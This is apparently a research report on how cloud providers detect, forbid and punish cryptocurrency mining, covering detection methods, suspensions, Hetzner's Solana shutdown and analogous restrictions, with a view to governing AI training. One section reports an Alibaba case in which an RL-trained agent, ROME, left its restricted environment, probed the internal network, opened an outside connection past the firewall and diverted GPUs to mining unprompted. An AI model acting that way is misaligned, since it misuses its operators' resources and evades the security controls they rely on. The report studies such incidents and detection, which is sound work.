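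The total value of newly mined Monero puts a rough ceiling on what a cloud provider could earn from Monero miners. In June 2026 the network was issuing about 430 XMR a day, worth about $149,000 at the price Kryptex gave, or $54 million a year. At September's higher price, the annual total would be about $87 million. AWS had sales of more than $100 billion in 2024, so even in the impossible case that every Monero miner in the world moved to AWS and paid it everything they earned, its sales would rise by less than 0.1%.

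The ceiling leaves out other currencies and customers who knowingly mine at a loss. But most Monero miners already have cheaper machines than a cloud could offer, and the actual loss of revenue is probably a tiny fraction of the total. A provider could easily recover it by preventing one fraud on the scale of Parks's. Banning mining therefore costs a provider almost nothing and may well save it money, whereas refusing a large AI training run would usually mean turning away a paying customer.

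## How do providers detect mining?

Mining is unusually easy to recognise, and providers have several ways to detect it. Most of the tools they describe publicly are security products that warn customers when someone may have broken into their accounts. Providers have published much less about how they look for customers who mine on purpose.

### Why mining stands out

Thousands of cryptocurrencies exist, but they use few mining algorithms. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) lists the 16 currencies that the ten largest mining pools supported, which used only 11 algorithms. Bitcoin and three of its offshoots shared one. Detection tools therefore have only a short list to recognize. New algorithms rarely surprise the tools' makers, because designers have to publish an algorithm before strangers will mine with it.

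A mining program also repeats the same calculation for as long as it runs. Most other demanding programs vary more in what they do. A video encoder reads a file, compresses it and stops, and a web server is busy only when visitors arrive.

Most miners also have to stay connected to a pool, which sends them jobs and receives their results. Most pools use some version of the Stratum protocol, which has standard messages for joining, logging in, receiving a job and submitting a result. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that in November 2023 the ten largest pools supplied over 92% of the computing power behind each currency it examined.

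Miners lose some income if they disguise these features. An AI training run, by contrast, doesn't use a mining pool and can finish without connecting to anything outside the provider's network.

### Orders and bills

A provider can detect a sudden order for hundreds of machines from data it already has. Each customer has a quota, a limit on how many processor cores it may use at once, and the provider reviews requests to raise it. According to Microsoft, which investigated mining on stolen Azure accounts in 2022 and 2023, attackers sometimes obtained a higher quota up to a month before they used it. Others used the existing quota in one region and moved to the next when it ran out.

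Microsoft describes one attacker who used a stolen login to order GPUs in region after region within three hours. Nobody had used a GPU in that customer's account before, and the login's owner had never ordered a machine of any kind. These attackers have to work fast to make money, so they automate their orders, and Microsoft found that the automation almost always left an unusual pattern.

Attackers can be faster than that. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, in which miners were running within 10 minutes of the first login. The attackers looked up the victim's quotas, then placed orders in "dry run" mode, in which AWS checks whether a user may order a machine without supplying one. They then created 14 groups of machines that could each grow to 999. AWS suggests that customers who never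 use dry runs should treat one as an early warning.

Using this information intrudes little on customers' privacy, since the provider already holds it for billing. Customers can also get alerts, such as Microsoft's "Mass provisioning of GPU virtual machines for possible cryptocurrency mining".

Orders show that a customer wants a lot of computing, but not what the computing is for. A company starting an AI project may also order GPUs for the first time, in large numbers and in regions it has not used before. Charles Parks, the Nebraska miner, exploited this ambiguity with his invented training company. Providers can also miss mining. If a company mines overnight on servers it has already rented for a year, neither its orders nor its bill will change.

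Microsoft considers stolen accounts harder to spot than free-trial abuse, because the thief uses a legitimate customer's login and can pass off new machines as that customer's own. A provider can reasonably be more suspicious of a new account, which has no history of legitimate use.

### Traffic to mining pools

Network records come closer to showing what a machine is doing. GuardDuty, AWS's service for detecting attacks, checks flow logs, which record the internet addresses a machine exchanged data with, and DNS logs, which record the domain names it looked up. If an address or name is on a list of those associated with cryptocurrency, GuardDuty produces a high-severity alert, according to AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types*.

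This method reveals whom a customer's machines communicate with, without reading the messages. That information can be sensitive for a law firm or a newspaper, but providers already handle this traffic.

GuardDuty's alert appears in the customer's account, and only if the customer has enabled GuardDuty. AWS advises customers who use a machine "to mine or manage cryptocurrency" to suppress the alert for that machine. This advice is odd because AWS's terms now forbid mining, and it may date from when customers could get approval. It makes more sense if GuardDuty is meant to protect customers from intruders. However, AWS staff can evidently see patterns across accounts, since GuardDuty's engineers discovered the 2025 campaign by noticing the same techniques in many of them.

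Google offers a similar service. Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices* explains that customers have to switch on DNS logging for it to catch lookups of known pools.

Lists of addresses can cause false alarms and miss real mining. GuardDuty's list covers cryptocurrency-related activity in general, so a customer who runs a node or manages a wallet may set off an alert without mining. Its alerts from flow logs miss traffic that uses IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Shi and colleagues emphasise a problem with address lists more generally, which is that pools change their addresses and some miners connect through private pools or intermediaries that are on no list. Most pools now also offer encryption, which prevents a network operator from recognising the Stratum messages.

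Encryption hides what the messages contain but not their size or timing. To test whether size and timing are enough to detect mining, Shi and colleagues mined seven currencies on their own network and recorded the encrypted traffic. More than half of the mining packets were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than a tenth of ordinary packets. They divided each connection into groups of ten packets, calculated statistics on the packets' lengths and timing, and used these to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories.

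The classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1. This common measure combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases that the classifier finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The score is impressive but would not carry over directly to a cloud, because Shi and colleagues used roughly equal amounts of mining and ordinary traffic. With that balance, 99% precision and recall mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 1% of the ordinary traffic. If only one connection in a thousand were mining, then out of a million connections the classifier would correctly flag 990 of the 1,000 mining connections but also about 9,990 ordinary ones, so 91% of its alarms would be false.

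Shi and colleagues therefore added a second step. Their system sends each suspicious address the request a miner would send to join a pool, then checks whether the reply looks like a pool's. In a test on 149 addresses of known pools, 147 gave a recognisable reply. This step should remove most false alarms, although a provider that used it would be sending messages to third parties based on a guess.

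The ordinary traffic came from a public 2017 dataset of 25 users' activity. Cloud servers exchange many small, regular messages for their own maintenance, so miners are probably harder to detect in a data centre than in this test.

### Reading a machine's memory from outside

Google Cloud sells a more direct detection service called Virtual Machine Threat Detection. Google's hypervisor reads the memory of a customer's running virtual machine without pausing it or installing anything inside it. The service analyses each program's name and processor use, along with information about the machine code that is running.

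It uses two main checks to identify mining. The first compares hashes of programs' memory with those of known mining software. This is precise but fragile, since even a small change to a program produces a different hash. The second searches for patterns in mining software, such as the fixed numbers built into a proof-of-work algorithm. A modified program still needs those numbers to calculate valid results, so this check should be harder to defeat.

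Google scans each machine as soon as the customer creates it and then every 30 minutes. A miner that starts just after a scan could run unnoticed for half an hour. That would cost the victim about $750 on a thousand of the 32-core servers priced in the worked example above, compared with the bills of over $300,000 that Microsoft has seen.

Scanning memory intrudes on privacy much more than reading orders or network logs does. Heim and colleagues wrote that providers do not normally inspect customers' code and data, but Google does so routinely when it scans memory. Google states that automated systems process the data, that it analyses only what it needs to detect threats, and that it scans memory in the region where the machine is located. The findings may leave that region.

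The alerts go to the customer's security team. Google turns the service on automatically for customers who pay for the Premium level of its security suite, but they can turn it off. That option is sensible in a product that protects customers from intruders, but a provider that wanted to catch its own customers mining could not offer it.

The service also can't examine every machine. Google's Confidential VMs use confidential computing, hardware protection that hides a customer's code and data even from the provider. The processor encrypts the machine's memory, so Virtual Machine Threat Detection can't scan it. The service doesn't support machines with Arm-based processors either, a widely used alternative to Intel's and AMD's. On Windows it detects only some miners, because Google has concentrated on programs for Linux.

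Even so, memory scanning is the clearest evidence that a provider can search ordinary virtual machines for a banned kind of program without the customer's help. The main obstacles on those machines are the provider's promises and what customers will tolerate.

Google also notifies customers of mining that it has detected itself. Dininger and Sundararajan (2025) explain in *Introducing Google Cloud Abuse Event Logging to enable automated incident remediation* that these notices used to arrive only by email but now also appear in customers' logs, so customers can program an automatic response. A sample notice has fields for the machine involved and the mining's start and end times. The announcement does not explain how Google recognises the mining, and Google promises the notices only on a "best-effort basis".

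In these notices, too, Google mostly treats the customer as a victim. Google Cloud tells recipients that mining usually follows a compromise, such as a leaked credential. Under Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, Premium customers who have followed Google's advice on detection can claim credits for the cost of unauthorised mining that its tools failed to detect. If the alert came late, they can claim the excess cost from the start of the attack until Google notified them. Google probably wouldn't offer this if it expected its tools to miss most attacks.

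### Software inside the machine

Customers can also install an agent, a small monitoring program that runs inside the machine and reports what other programs are doing. AWS sells one as GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring, which can identify which process is mining. That is more useful than a suspicious internet address to someone who has to clean up the machine. AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* warns that an attacker may control some of what the logs contain, such as file paths, so the information is not completely reliable.

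An agent can't reliably detect mining by looking for a process that uses the whole processor, because mining malware can limit its own use. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which two common families of mining malware, limited in this way, ran next to ordinary web servers and databases. Some of the miners used about as much of the processor as the ordinary programs, and others used less.

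Park and colleagues instead monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or to give up its turn on the processor. Three of the four malware families they examined made the call to give up their turn unusually often. Recording every call by every program would slow a busy server, so their system, CryptoGuard, works in two steps.

In the first step, the agent keeps approximate totals of each type of call made across the whole machine. It stores them in a small grid of counters, which in the researchers' example has three rows of 272. A hash function assigns each type of call to one counter in each row, and the agent adds one to all three whenever a program makes that call. Two types of call can share a counter, which makes its total too high, so the agent uses the lowest of the three as its estimate. The grid stays the same size however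 many programs are running. A neural network then uses the changing totals to classify the machine as suspicious or not.

CryptoGuard takes the second step only for suspicious machines. It examines individual programs' recent calls in sequence and tries to identify the miner and its malware family.

On 123 samples of real mining malware, CryptoGuard achieved an F1 score of 96% in the first step and 92% in the second. It added only 0.06% to the processor's load, so the extra load is not much of an obstacle to monitoring. However, the samples came from a collection published in 2022, and newer malware might make a different mix of calls.

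Agents have access to more than any other method, including file names and the behaviour of every program. This is not a serious privacy problem for a company monitoring its own servers, because the company receives the alerts and already controls the data. Customers would probably object strongly if the provider required an agent on every machine.

Such a requirement would also be hard to enforce, because customers control the software on their machines and can remove the agent or feed it false information. Agents are therefore useful against cryptojackers, whom the customer wants to catch, but do little against customers who mine deliberately.

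### Hardware counters

Processors contain registers that count low-level events, such as failures to find data in the cache (a small store of fast memory) and wrong guesses about which instruction comes next. Engineers use these counts to make software run faster. Gangwal and colleagues used them to recognise mining, on the theory that a program repeating one algorithm millions of times will produce a characteristic mix of events.

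The researchers recorded 28 kinds of event, including some that the operating system counts, on two laptops with different Intel processors. They ran miners for 11 currencies, each with a different algorithm, and 11 other tasks. They chose most of the other tasks to be demanding, such as 3D rendering, video encoding, a molecular simulation and a computer game. One was a small machine-learning program. They recorded each program 50 times, for 30 seconds each time, taking ten readings a second. They then reduced the readings for each event to 12 statistics, such as the mean and the variance, which gave 28 × 12 = 336 numbers per recording.

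Gangwal and colleagues used two standard kinds of classifier to separate mining from the other tasks. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts recordings by a series of simple tests on the numbers. A support vector machine uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. The researchers trained both on 90% of the recordings, tested them on the remaining 10% and repeated this ten times.

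| Accuracy at separating mining from other tasks | First laptop | Second laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.9% |
| Support vector machine | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Five-second recordings gave nearly the same results. The classifiers also recognised Bitcoin mining by programs missing from the training data, as the theory predicts, because every Bitcoin miner has to run the same algorithm. But a classifier trained on one model of processor did not work on another. A provider would have to collect new examples for every type of processor it rents out. This would be tedious but possible, since a provider buys thousands of each type.

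The test conditions were much easier than those in a cloud. The researchers recorded one program at a time, skipped its start-up phase and restarted the laptop between recordings. In a data centre, several customers' programs may share one processor, and a miner may run beside other work. The method does have some commercial use, as Google lists hardware counters among the data that Virtual Machine Threat Detection analyses.

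Counters reveal less than memory scans because they show what kind of work a processor is doing without exposing the data. The provider may read them from the hypervisor, while software inside the machine generally needs administrator rights to do so, according to *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025).

Gangwal and colleagues predicted that miners could hide from their method only by earning less. A miner could slow down or run other calculations at the same time to blur the pattern, but both would reduce its guesses per second and therefore its expected income. The researchers did not test this, and they assumed that attackers would want to mine as fast as possible.

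That assumption looks too strong for people who don't pay for the machines. A thief's total takings depend on two things:

total earned = earnings per hour × hours before somebody stops the mining.

A miner who runs at half speed earns half as much per hour, but earns more overall if the mining lasts more than twice as long. Park and colleagues report that recent malware limits its own processor use, and that one mining operation, WatchDog, ran undetected for two years. Slowing down is much worse for a customer who pays to rent the machines, because it makes an already large loss larger. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a 2026 study, applies the same reasoning to customers who might disguise AI training.

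All of these tests used ordinary processors, but AI developers and many cloud miners use GPUs. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) compares readings from an Nvidia GPU under several kinds of load. During simulated training, the chip drew 349 watts and the readings showed its cores fully in use. When it ran a stand-in for a mining program, it drew a steady 87 watts, about twice its idle power, but the readings showed no core use.

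The two loads are easy to tell apart, but the second doesn't look much like real mining. Someone mining for money would want to keep the GPU's cores busy, because a program that left them idle would earn very little. The result is better evidence that training has a distinctive profile than that GPU readings would expose a competent miner.

### A miner that nobody had asked for

In a recent case at Alibaba, an AI agent mined cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how researchers there trained a model called ROME through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. ROME's tasks required it to write and run code, and it was supposed to stay inside a restricted environment.

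Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the researchers' training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an ordinary cause, such as a badly configured server or an intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals across several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when the model was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the model had started the actions that caused it. In one episode, the model had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let somebody get past the firewall. It had also diverted some of the GPUs to mining, though none of the tasks included instructions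 to do either.

The researchers interpret this as a side effect of reinforcement learning. Their account omits the currency, the amount mined and the wallet's owner, so it is hard to judge how deliberate or competent the mining was. The evidence that the model's own actions caused the traffic is stronger, because the timing matched repeatedly and the logs contained the commands.

Order and billing data would probably have missed this miner, because it used GPUs that the team had already reserved for heavy work. The training metrics did not reveal it either. The first warning came from network monitoring, but the firewall could only show that a server was behaving suspiciously. The team could identify the model as the source only with training logs that a cloud provider would not ordinarily have.

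## What happens to customers who mine, and do the bans work?

A customer whose account is used for mining usually gets a warning, loses the machines if the mining continues, and can appeal. Providers can enforce the bans quickly, but there is little evidence of how much mining the bans prevent. None of the largest providers appears to publish how many customers it has warned, suspended or expelled for mining.

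### From alert to closed account

Suppose an intruder steals a login from a small company and starts mining in its Google Cloud project, a grouping of related machines and data. According to Google's *Policy violations FAQ*, Google's algorithms look for suspicious projects partly by comparing each project's behaviour with its past use and with typical malicious behaviour. When the algorithms flag this project, Google emails its owner, who is supposed to fix the problem immediately.

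If a project's owner doesn't stop the mining after a warning, Google may suspend the project, and it may skip the warning if the violation creates a security emergency. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* explain that suspension stops everything running in the project, so a company's website could go down along with the miner. After nine months of suspension, Google marks the project for deletion, which takes about another 30 days.

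Google can also suspend more than a single project. A user who consistently breaks the rules may lose access to all of Google Cloud but keep Gmail. For egregious violations, Google may disable the user's entire Google account, including personal photos and files. It can suspend a billing account over missed payments or suspected fraud, which stops every project the account pays for.

To appeal, the company has to explain what caused the mining, whether it was intentional, whether an intruder was involved and how the company has fixed the problem. Google promises an answer within two business days, but ErikaB (2026), a manager of Google's customer forum, acknowledged in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* that customers sometimes wait up to three weeks. ErikaB also warned that a second appeal can send a customer to the back of the queue. This advice covered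 suspensions in general, so appeals over mining may be faster or slower. Google's contract obliges it to lift a suspension once the customer has resolved the cause, according to an extract in the forum thread *Suspended for allegedly sending queries to websites to artificially increase traffic*.

The company may still have to pay for the thief's mining. Google Cloud investigates reports of unauthorised charges but holds customers responsible for those that result from poor security.

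On paper, AWS gives customers more time. Under clause 1.4 of its service terms, if AWS reasonably believes a customer's content breaks a material term of the contract, it notifies the customer and may ask them to remove the content. A mining program the customer installed presumably counts as content. If the customer hasn't acted within two business days, AWS may remove or disable the program. AWS may suspend services only to the extent that it can't remove or disable it, which is a narrower remedy than stopping a whole project.

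Mining for 48 hours on a thousand of the servers in the earlier example, at $1.50 an hour each, would cost $72,000. If AWS sent the notice on a Friday afternoon, the deadline would fall on Tuesday and the cost would reach $144,000. Google Cloud warns that miners often attack at weekends, on holidays and at night.

AWS can act without notice if the content is illegal, if it may disrupt or threaten the services, or if the law or a government order requires it. A thief's mining could easily fall under one of these exceptions. Mining by a customer who pays for the machines and disturbs nobody probably would not, so that customer should get the full two days. AWS also closes the accounts of repeat offenders "in appropriate circumstances".

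Customers must also give AWS accurate information when they ask for higher usage limits. A miner who made up a business to get more machines, as Charles Parks did, would break this rule before mining anything.

The option to charge free-tier miners standard rates has nearly disappeared. AWS now keeps it only in its "Legacy" terms, for customers who still have the older 12-month offers. The July 2025 free-tier terms have no mining clause, so the general ban applies to new customers. AWS now limits its losses mainly by capping what it gives away, which it can do without having to detect mining. A new customer gets $100 in credits and can earn more, and a free account expires after six months or when the credits run out.

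### Google's cover for undetected mining

If a victim pays the bill for stolen machine time, the provider earns money from the mining, which gives it an incentive to overlook such theft. Google weakened this incentive in June 2023 by launching the reimbursement programme mentioned above (Weiss 2023, *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*). Jess Leroy, a director of product management at Google Cloud, told Weiss that the company was confident in its detection tools and wanted to "put our money where our mouth is".

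The offer was still in place in 2026. Google had the terms online in June, and in August its guide to detecting mining still listed the conditions for qualifying. The maximum remains $1 million per customer in any 12 months, but the Google Cloud terms limit the cover in several ways:

- The credits expire after a year and have no cash value.
- Google excludes machines that its memory scanner can't examine, all Windows machines and several other Google Cloud services.
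- Customers must have the required detection tools switched on throughout their organisation, not only on the machines that were attacked.
- The deadline for a claim is 30 days after the attack began, even if nobody had noticed it by then. A customer whose machines had secretly mined for two months would therefore be too late.
- Google pays nothing for mining that continues after it has warned the customer. A warning about a leaked credential is enough, even if Google never detects the mining itself.

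In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, Google described its approach as putting its "skin in the game". The cover gives Google a reason to detect mining early. It also gives Google a reason to send a warning whenever it is in doubt, because a warning ends its liability and the programme does not penalise false alarms. Google has less incentive to stop the mining, because it leaves that to customers once it has warned them.

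Customers who claim must, on request, share evidence such as the mining program and the attack logs, which Google uses to improve its detection. Google doesn't appear to have published how many claims it has received or paid, so outsiders can't judge from claims how often its tools miss an attack.

The programme does not cover mining that customers start themselves, so it gives Google no financial reason to look for miners who pay their bills.

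### Hetzner cuts off Solana

The best-documented case of a provider enforcing such a rule against many customers at once involved staking rather than mining, at the German hosting company Hetzner. Hetzner had earlier banned mining on its storage service because of Chia, a cryptocurrency that people mine by filling disks with data. TechRadar's *This top cloud hosting provider has banned cryptomining* reports that Hetzner had seen a sudden rise in orders for servers with large disks and feared that Chia would wear the disks out.

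In August 2022 Hetzner said its ban prohibited customers from using its products for anything "even remotely related" to mining, including running a single node, according to Fernau's *Data Giant Shocks Ethereum With Ban on Mining*. The ban also covered proof of stake and trading. Hetzner then hosted about 10% of Ethereum's nodes and was still discussing what to do about them, according to The Block's *Host of 10% of Ethereum nodes prohibits crypto usage, discussing consequences* (2022).

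Ten weeks later, on 2 November, Hetzner blocked another network, Solana, which uses proof of stake. Solana's validators are the computers that check transactions and add blocks. More than 1,000 of them went offline, along with 22% of the network's staked coins, according to The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access*. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly lower figure of 19.8%. Hetzner told at least one operator to remove all Solana activity from the server to get the account unlocked, according to CryptoSlate's *Cloud service provider Hetzner blocks access for Solana validators over TOS breach* (2022).

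Solana kept running because it needs only validators holding just over two-thirds of the stake to agree, as Helius' *Measuring Solana’s Decentralization* explains, but the margin was not very large. Sam Padilla, a developer at Google Cloud, estimated that Hetzner, Equinix and AWS together hosted validators with 65% of the stake, according to ForkLog's *Hetzner blocks access to Solana node servers* (2022). If Hetzner had 20%, the larger of the other two must have had at least 22.5%. If that company had also cut off Solana that day, more than 42% of the stake would have gone offline and the network would have stopped.

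Most of the validators moved to other data centres. The share of stake offline had fallen below 10% by the time CryptoSlate published its story and to 3.39% by the time ForkLog did. The Solana Foundation (2023), which supports the network, reported that nearly all the affected validators were running elsewhere within a few days and that almost all the stake was back within a few weeks. The foundation has an interest in making Solana look robust, but the news reports support its account of a quick recovery. Some of the early improvement may have come from coin owners switching to validators that were still online, as Solana's co-founder had urged.

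Ju and colleagues measured the recovery in another way, by asking how widely validators shared the work of producing blocks. They used Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is each validator's share of the day's blocks. A network with entropy H is as dispersed as one with 2ᴴ validators that all produce the same number of blocks. They estimate that the shutdown reduced Solana's entropy by about 0.38 bits, equivalent to losing 23% of those equal validators, and that it took about 49 days to recover. Their data end 50 days after the shutdown, so they can't show whether the recovery lasted.

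Bitcoin took over six months to recover in the same sense after China banned mining in May 2021. Its miners had to ship specialised machines abroad, whereas a Solana operator could rent another server and coin owners could reassign their stake online. Ju and colleagues conclude that networks recover faster when participants can easily move the resources they need. A ban by one cloud provider will therefore displace an activity quickly if customers can rent suitable machines elsewhere.

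After Hetzner's August announcement, VPSBG, a smaller competitor, advertised that it allowed both nodes and mining. By November 2026, four companies, TeraSwitch, Cherry Servers, Latitude.sh and OVH, hosted about 60% of Solana's stake, according to validators.solutions' *Solana validator network report*. Hetzner was not among the 30 largest networks listed, the smallest of which had 0.3% of the stake. Hetzner has therefore kept nearly all of Solana's stake off its machines, or at least operators have not wanted to return.

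Hetzner does not seem to have treated Ethereum the same way. It still hosted more than 12% of Ethereum's nodes after the Solana shutdown, according to ForkLog. Two years later, *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024) found that Hetzner hosted more of the Ethereum computers identified in the study than any other cloud provider. In July 2026, Hetzner, AWS and OVH together hosted roughly 40% of all Ethereum nodes, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Ethereum After the Merge*.

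Hetzner may have dropped the wider rule since 2022. The relevant clause in its *Cloud and vServer Service Agreement* forbids only applications "used to mine crypto currencies". Alexander Neumuller, who leads the Cambridge research, also thought the rule on nodes might have changed, according to The Block's *Cambridge research puts 31% of Ethereum node activity in the US* (2026).

Hetzner did not answer reporters' questions about why it had singled out Solana. It may have been concerned about strain on its hardware. Helius recommends that Solana validators have 512 gigabytes of memory and disks that can withstand heavy writing, and Hetzner had already banned Chia over disk wear. This is a guess, but it would explain why Hetzner tolerated a lighter network under the same rule. Google openly makes a similar distinction by requiring approval for mining but not for activities that use few resources,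 such as proof of stake.

### Is there less mining?

Mining's share of attacks on cloud customers, the closest thing to a trend, has changed little. According to Weiss, Google found that intruders mined on nearly two-thirds of hacked accounts in the second quarter of 2022. The share was only slightly lower by the first half of 2024, as the figures above show. Google's approval rule was in force throughout this period, so it didn't drive miners away from stolen accounts.

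These percentages are a poor test of the bans, though. Mining's share can fall because thieves have started stealing more data, even if they mine as much as before. It can also stay the same while the total number of attacks falls. And a ban in the account owner's contract with Google is unlikely to deter a thief who has already broken into the account.

A ban can still limit the damage if the provider stops the mining sooner. A 2021 Google study found that attackers often installed mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud adds cryptomining protection following widespread exploitation*. Google's memory scanner may not check the machine for another half an hour. The most useful measure would be how many hours the average miner runs before the provider intervenes, but no large provider seems to publish it. Google's scanning schedule doesn't show how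 often the scans find miners.

Closing accounts does little to stop people who can easily open more, as Parks and the PurpleUrchin group did. To stop such people, a provider also has to check who is opening accounts and limit what new customers can use.

It is even harder to tell whether the bans deter honest customers, because few would mine at such a loss anyway. Microsoft could compare how many paying Azure customers mined before and after its rule took effect in December 2022, but it hasn't published such a comparison. Without one, the price of the machines could explain the near-absence of honest cloud miners just as easily as the ban.

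### Wrongful suspensions

Google says its algorithms wrongly flag customers' intentional behaviour as malicious in "extremely rare instances". It gives no figures, and the phrase could mean a small share of all projects or a small share of those flagged. If miners are rare, even a low error rate among legitimate projects could mean that many of the flagged projects are legitimate, as with the traffic classifier described earlier.

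Several customers have complained publicly that Google suspended them for mining they hadn't done:

- The owner of a web app for live entertainment events wrote in *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining* that Google had locked them out of the whole project, including its logs.
- davedw, in *Project stopped due to "potential violation*, described a program that frequently checked for new products and posted them to a chat channel. It ran on the free tier. Google stopped responding after davedw had explained what it did.
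- In *Project repeatedly suspended*, a hobbyist reported four suspensions while processing data in batches that took one to two hours each. The hobbyist had checked for intruders each time and found none.

These are the customers' own accounts, and some of the customers may have had a miner on their machines without knowing it. The accounts also can't show how common false alarms are, because only some customers complain in public. But the programs they describe could plausibly cause false alarms. Like a miner, a program that processes data for hours keeps a machine busy, and one that constantly contacts an outside service produces regular traffic.

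The web app's owner also had a problem with the appeal. Google asks customers what caused the mining and whether an intruder was involved, and advises them to check their logs, but someone who has lost access to the logs can't easily answer. The hobbyist asked support what had triggered the suspensions and was told only to review the acceptable use policy. Google may have good reason to keep its methods secret, since miners could use the details to avoid detection, but an innocent customer then can't know what to change.

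The hobbyist could not justify staying with Google if the suspensions continued. Google would lose very little money if such a customer left, but it would have to be much more careful about suspending a company renting thousands of accelerators.

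## What other kinds of computing have been restricted as a class?

Companies and governments have restricted mining and other kinds of computing regardless of who the customer is. AWS used to require approval for security tests, Google forbids people to create deepfakes on one of its services, and Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed mining down. In Canada, British Columbia refuses to connect large new mining operations to its main power grid and has started to ration power for AI data centres.

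The longer-lasting of these rules mostly limit something the provider can measure, such as traffic, number of machines or power use. Rules that depend on recognising a particular use have been easier to evade. There are too few cases to be sure of this pattern, and the rule on power for AI is too new to judge.

| Rule | Whom it excludes | How it defines the class | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|
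| AWS, approval for security tests | Customers who have not asked first | Simulated attacks on the customer's own systems | Dropped for eight services in March 2019 |
| AWS, limits on simulated floods of traffic | Testers without AWS's approval, and very large tests | Type of test and volume of traffic | Yes |
| Cloud quotas | Customers who want more machines than the provider will allow | Number of machines, whatever they run | Yes |
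| Google Colab, ban on deepfakes | All users | What the user is making | Still listed in 2024, but patchy enforcement at first |
| Nvidia, mining limiter | Miners using certain gaming cards | Mining calculations | Largely ineffective, and gone by October 2022 |
| British Columbia, no power for new miners | Mining projects above a minimum size | Intended use and electrical capacity | Yes, and now permanent |
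| British Columbia, rationed power for AI | Large new data centres that lose a competition | Share of electricity used for AI, and capacity | In force since early 2026 |

### Security tests

A penetration test is a simulated attack that a system's owner arranges to find its weaknesses. AWS customers once needed permission to run such tests, even on software they had installed themselves. AWS explained in *What's New in AWS Security* that the tests normally violated its acceptable use policy because they were often indistinguishable from real attacks. It set up an approval procedure so that it would not respond to a test as if it were a real attack.

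AWS accepted the testing itself, which it called an important part of developing software, but harmless and harmful activity looked the same from outside. Requiring approval solved this by having harmless customers identify themselves in advance. The same problem could arise with AI, since a legitimate biology model and a dangerous one may produce very similar telemetry.

AWS required customers to submit a request form at least 48 hours before a penetration test and wait for confirmation, according to Triaxiom Security's *How do I fill out the AWS Penetration Testing Request Form?* To serve its purpose, the form must have asked for at least the systems to be tested and the time of the test. This information is much easier to supply than proof that an AI model will be safe.

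In March 2019 AWS stopped requiring permission for penetration tests on eight services, according to its *Penetration Testing* page at the time. AWS does not appear to have explained why. The old rule delayed people trying to make their systems safer. Auth0, which sells login software, welcomed the change in *AWS Increases Security Scan Freedom* because its security team no longer had to wait for permission. The change also saved AWS the work of answering requests that it presumably granted in most cases.

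AWS kept control of the riskier tests. Customers still could not test AWS's own infrastructure, and a 2022 version of AWS's *Penetration Testing* page prohibits several ways of flooding a system with requests. Companies that resell AWS services are responsible for their customers' tests. AWS's *Load and penetration testing* bars customers from running any penetration tests on one service, Connect Customer, because of the "inherent risk of damage".

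AWS has separate rules for simulated denial-of-service attacks, in which a tester floods a system with traffic to see whether it stays up. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* requires the customer to hire a testing company that AWS has approved, and the target must have AWS's paid protection against such attacks. The traffic may not exceed 20 gigabits or 50,000 requests a second, and none of it may come from AWS's own machines. AWS can order the tester to stop at any time.

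An approved testing company doesn't need AWS's permission for each test within these limits, but it has to apply at least 14 days ahead for a larger one. A provider could similarly approve AI developers once and review only their unusual requests. This would take far less staff time than reviewing every training run, but the provider would have to trust the developers more.

### Quotas on accelerators

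Cloud customers already need a kind of approval to rent many accelerators. A new customer starts with a low quota and has to ask for more. The provider can refuse, grant part of the request or ask what the machines are for. AWS requires the information in such a request to be accurate, under clause 1.5 of its service terms.

Providers use quotas to manage capacity and credit risk. They have a limited number of accelerators and don't want to promise the same ones to several customers. They also bill many customers after use, so a high quota is effectively a loan. For these purposes, a provider needs to know whether the customer will pay and how long it will keep the machines, but has little reason to care whether the customer is training a language model or simulating the weather.

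A quota still limits the size of a training run, since total FLOP depends on how many chips run and for how long. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a customer with 1,000 accelerators would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The provider can enforce this limit without inspecting the workload, as with the eight-core cap on Google's free trial.

Customers can get around quotas by spreading their work over several accounts or regions, as some miners have done. This works well for mining because each machine can run independently, but less well for a large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and are best kept close together.

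Quotas have probably lasted because they serve the provider's own interests every day, even if nobody ever misuses a machine. But they are a weak safeguard against dangerous training by a rich company, because its good credit makes approval more likely.

### Deepfakes on Google Colab

Google Colab lets people write code in a web browser and run it on Google's machines. Students and researchers often use it for small AI experiments because it offers free GPU access. In 2022 Google added creating deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or images of people, to Colab's list of banned uses. The list already included cryptocurrency mining and denial-of-service attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab*.

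Of these cases, this is the closest to a ban on an AI workload. Before the change, people had used Colab to train face-swapping models with two programs, DeepFaceLab and FaceSwap. Colab's GPUs are meant for training models, and Google banned one kind of training while still allowing the rest.

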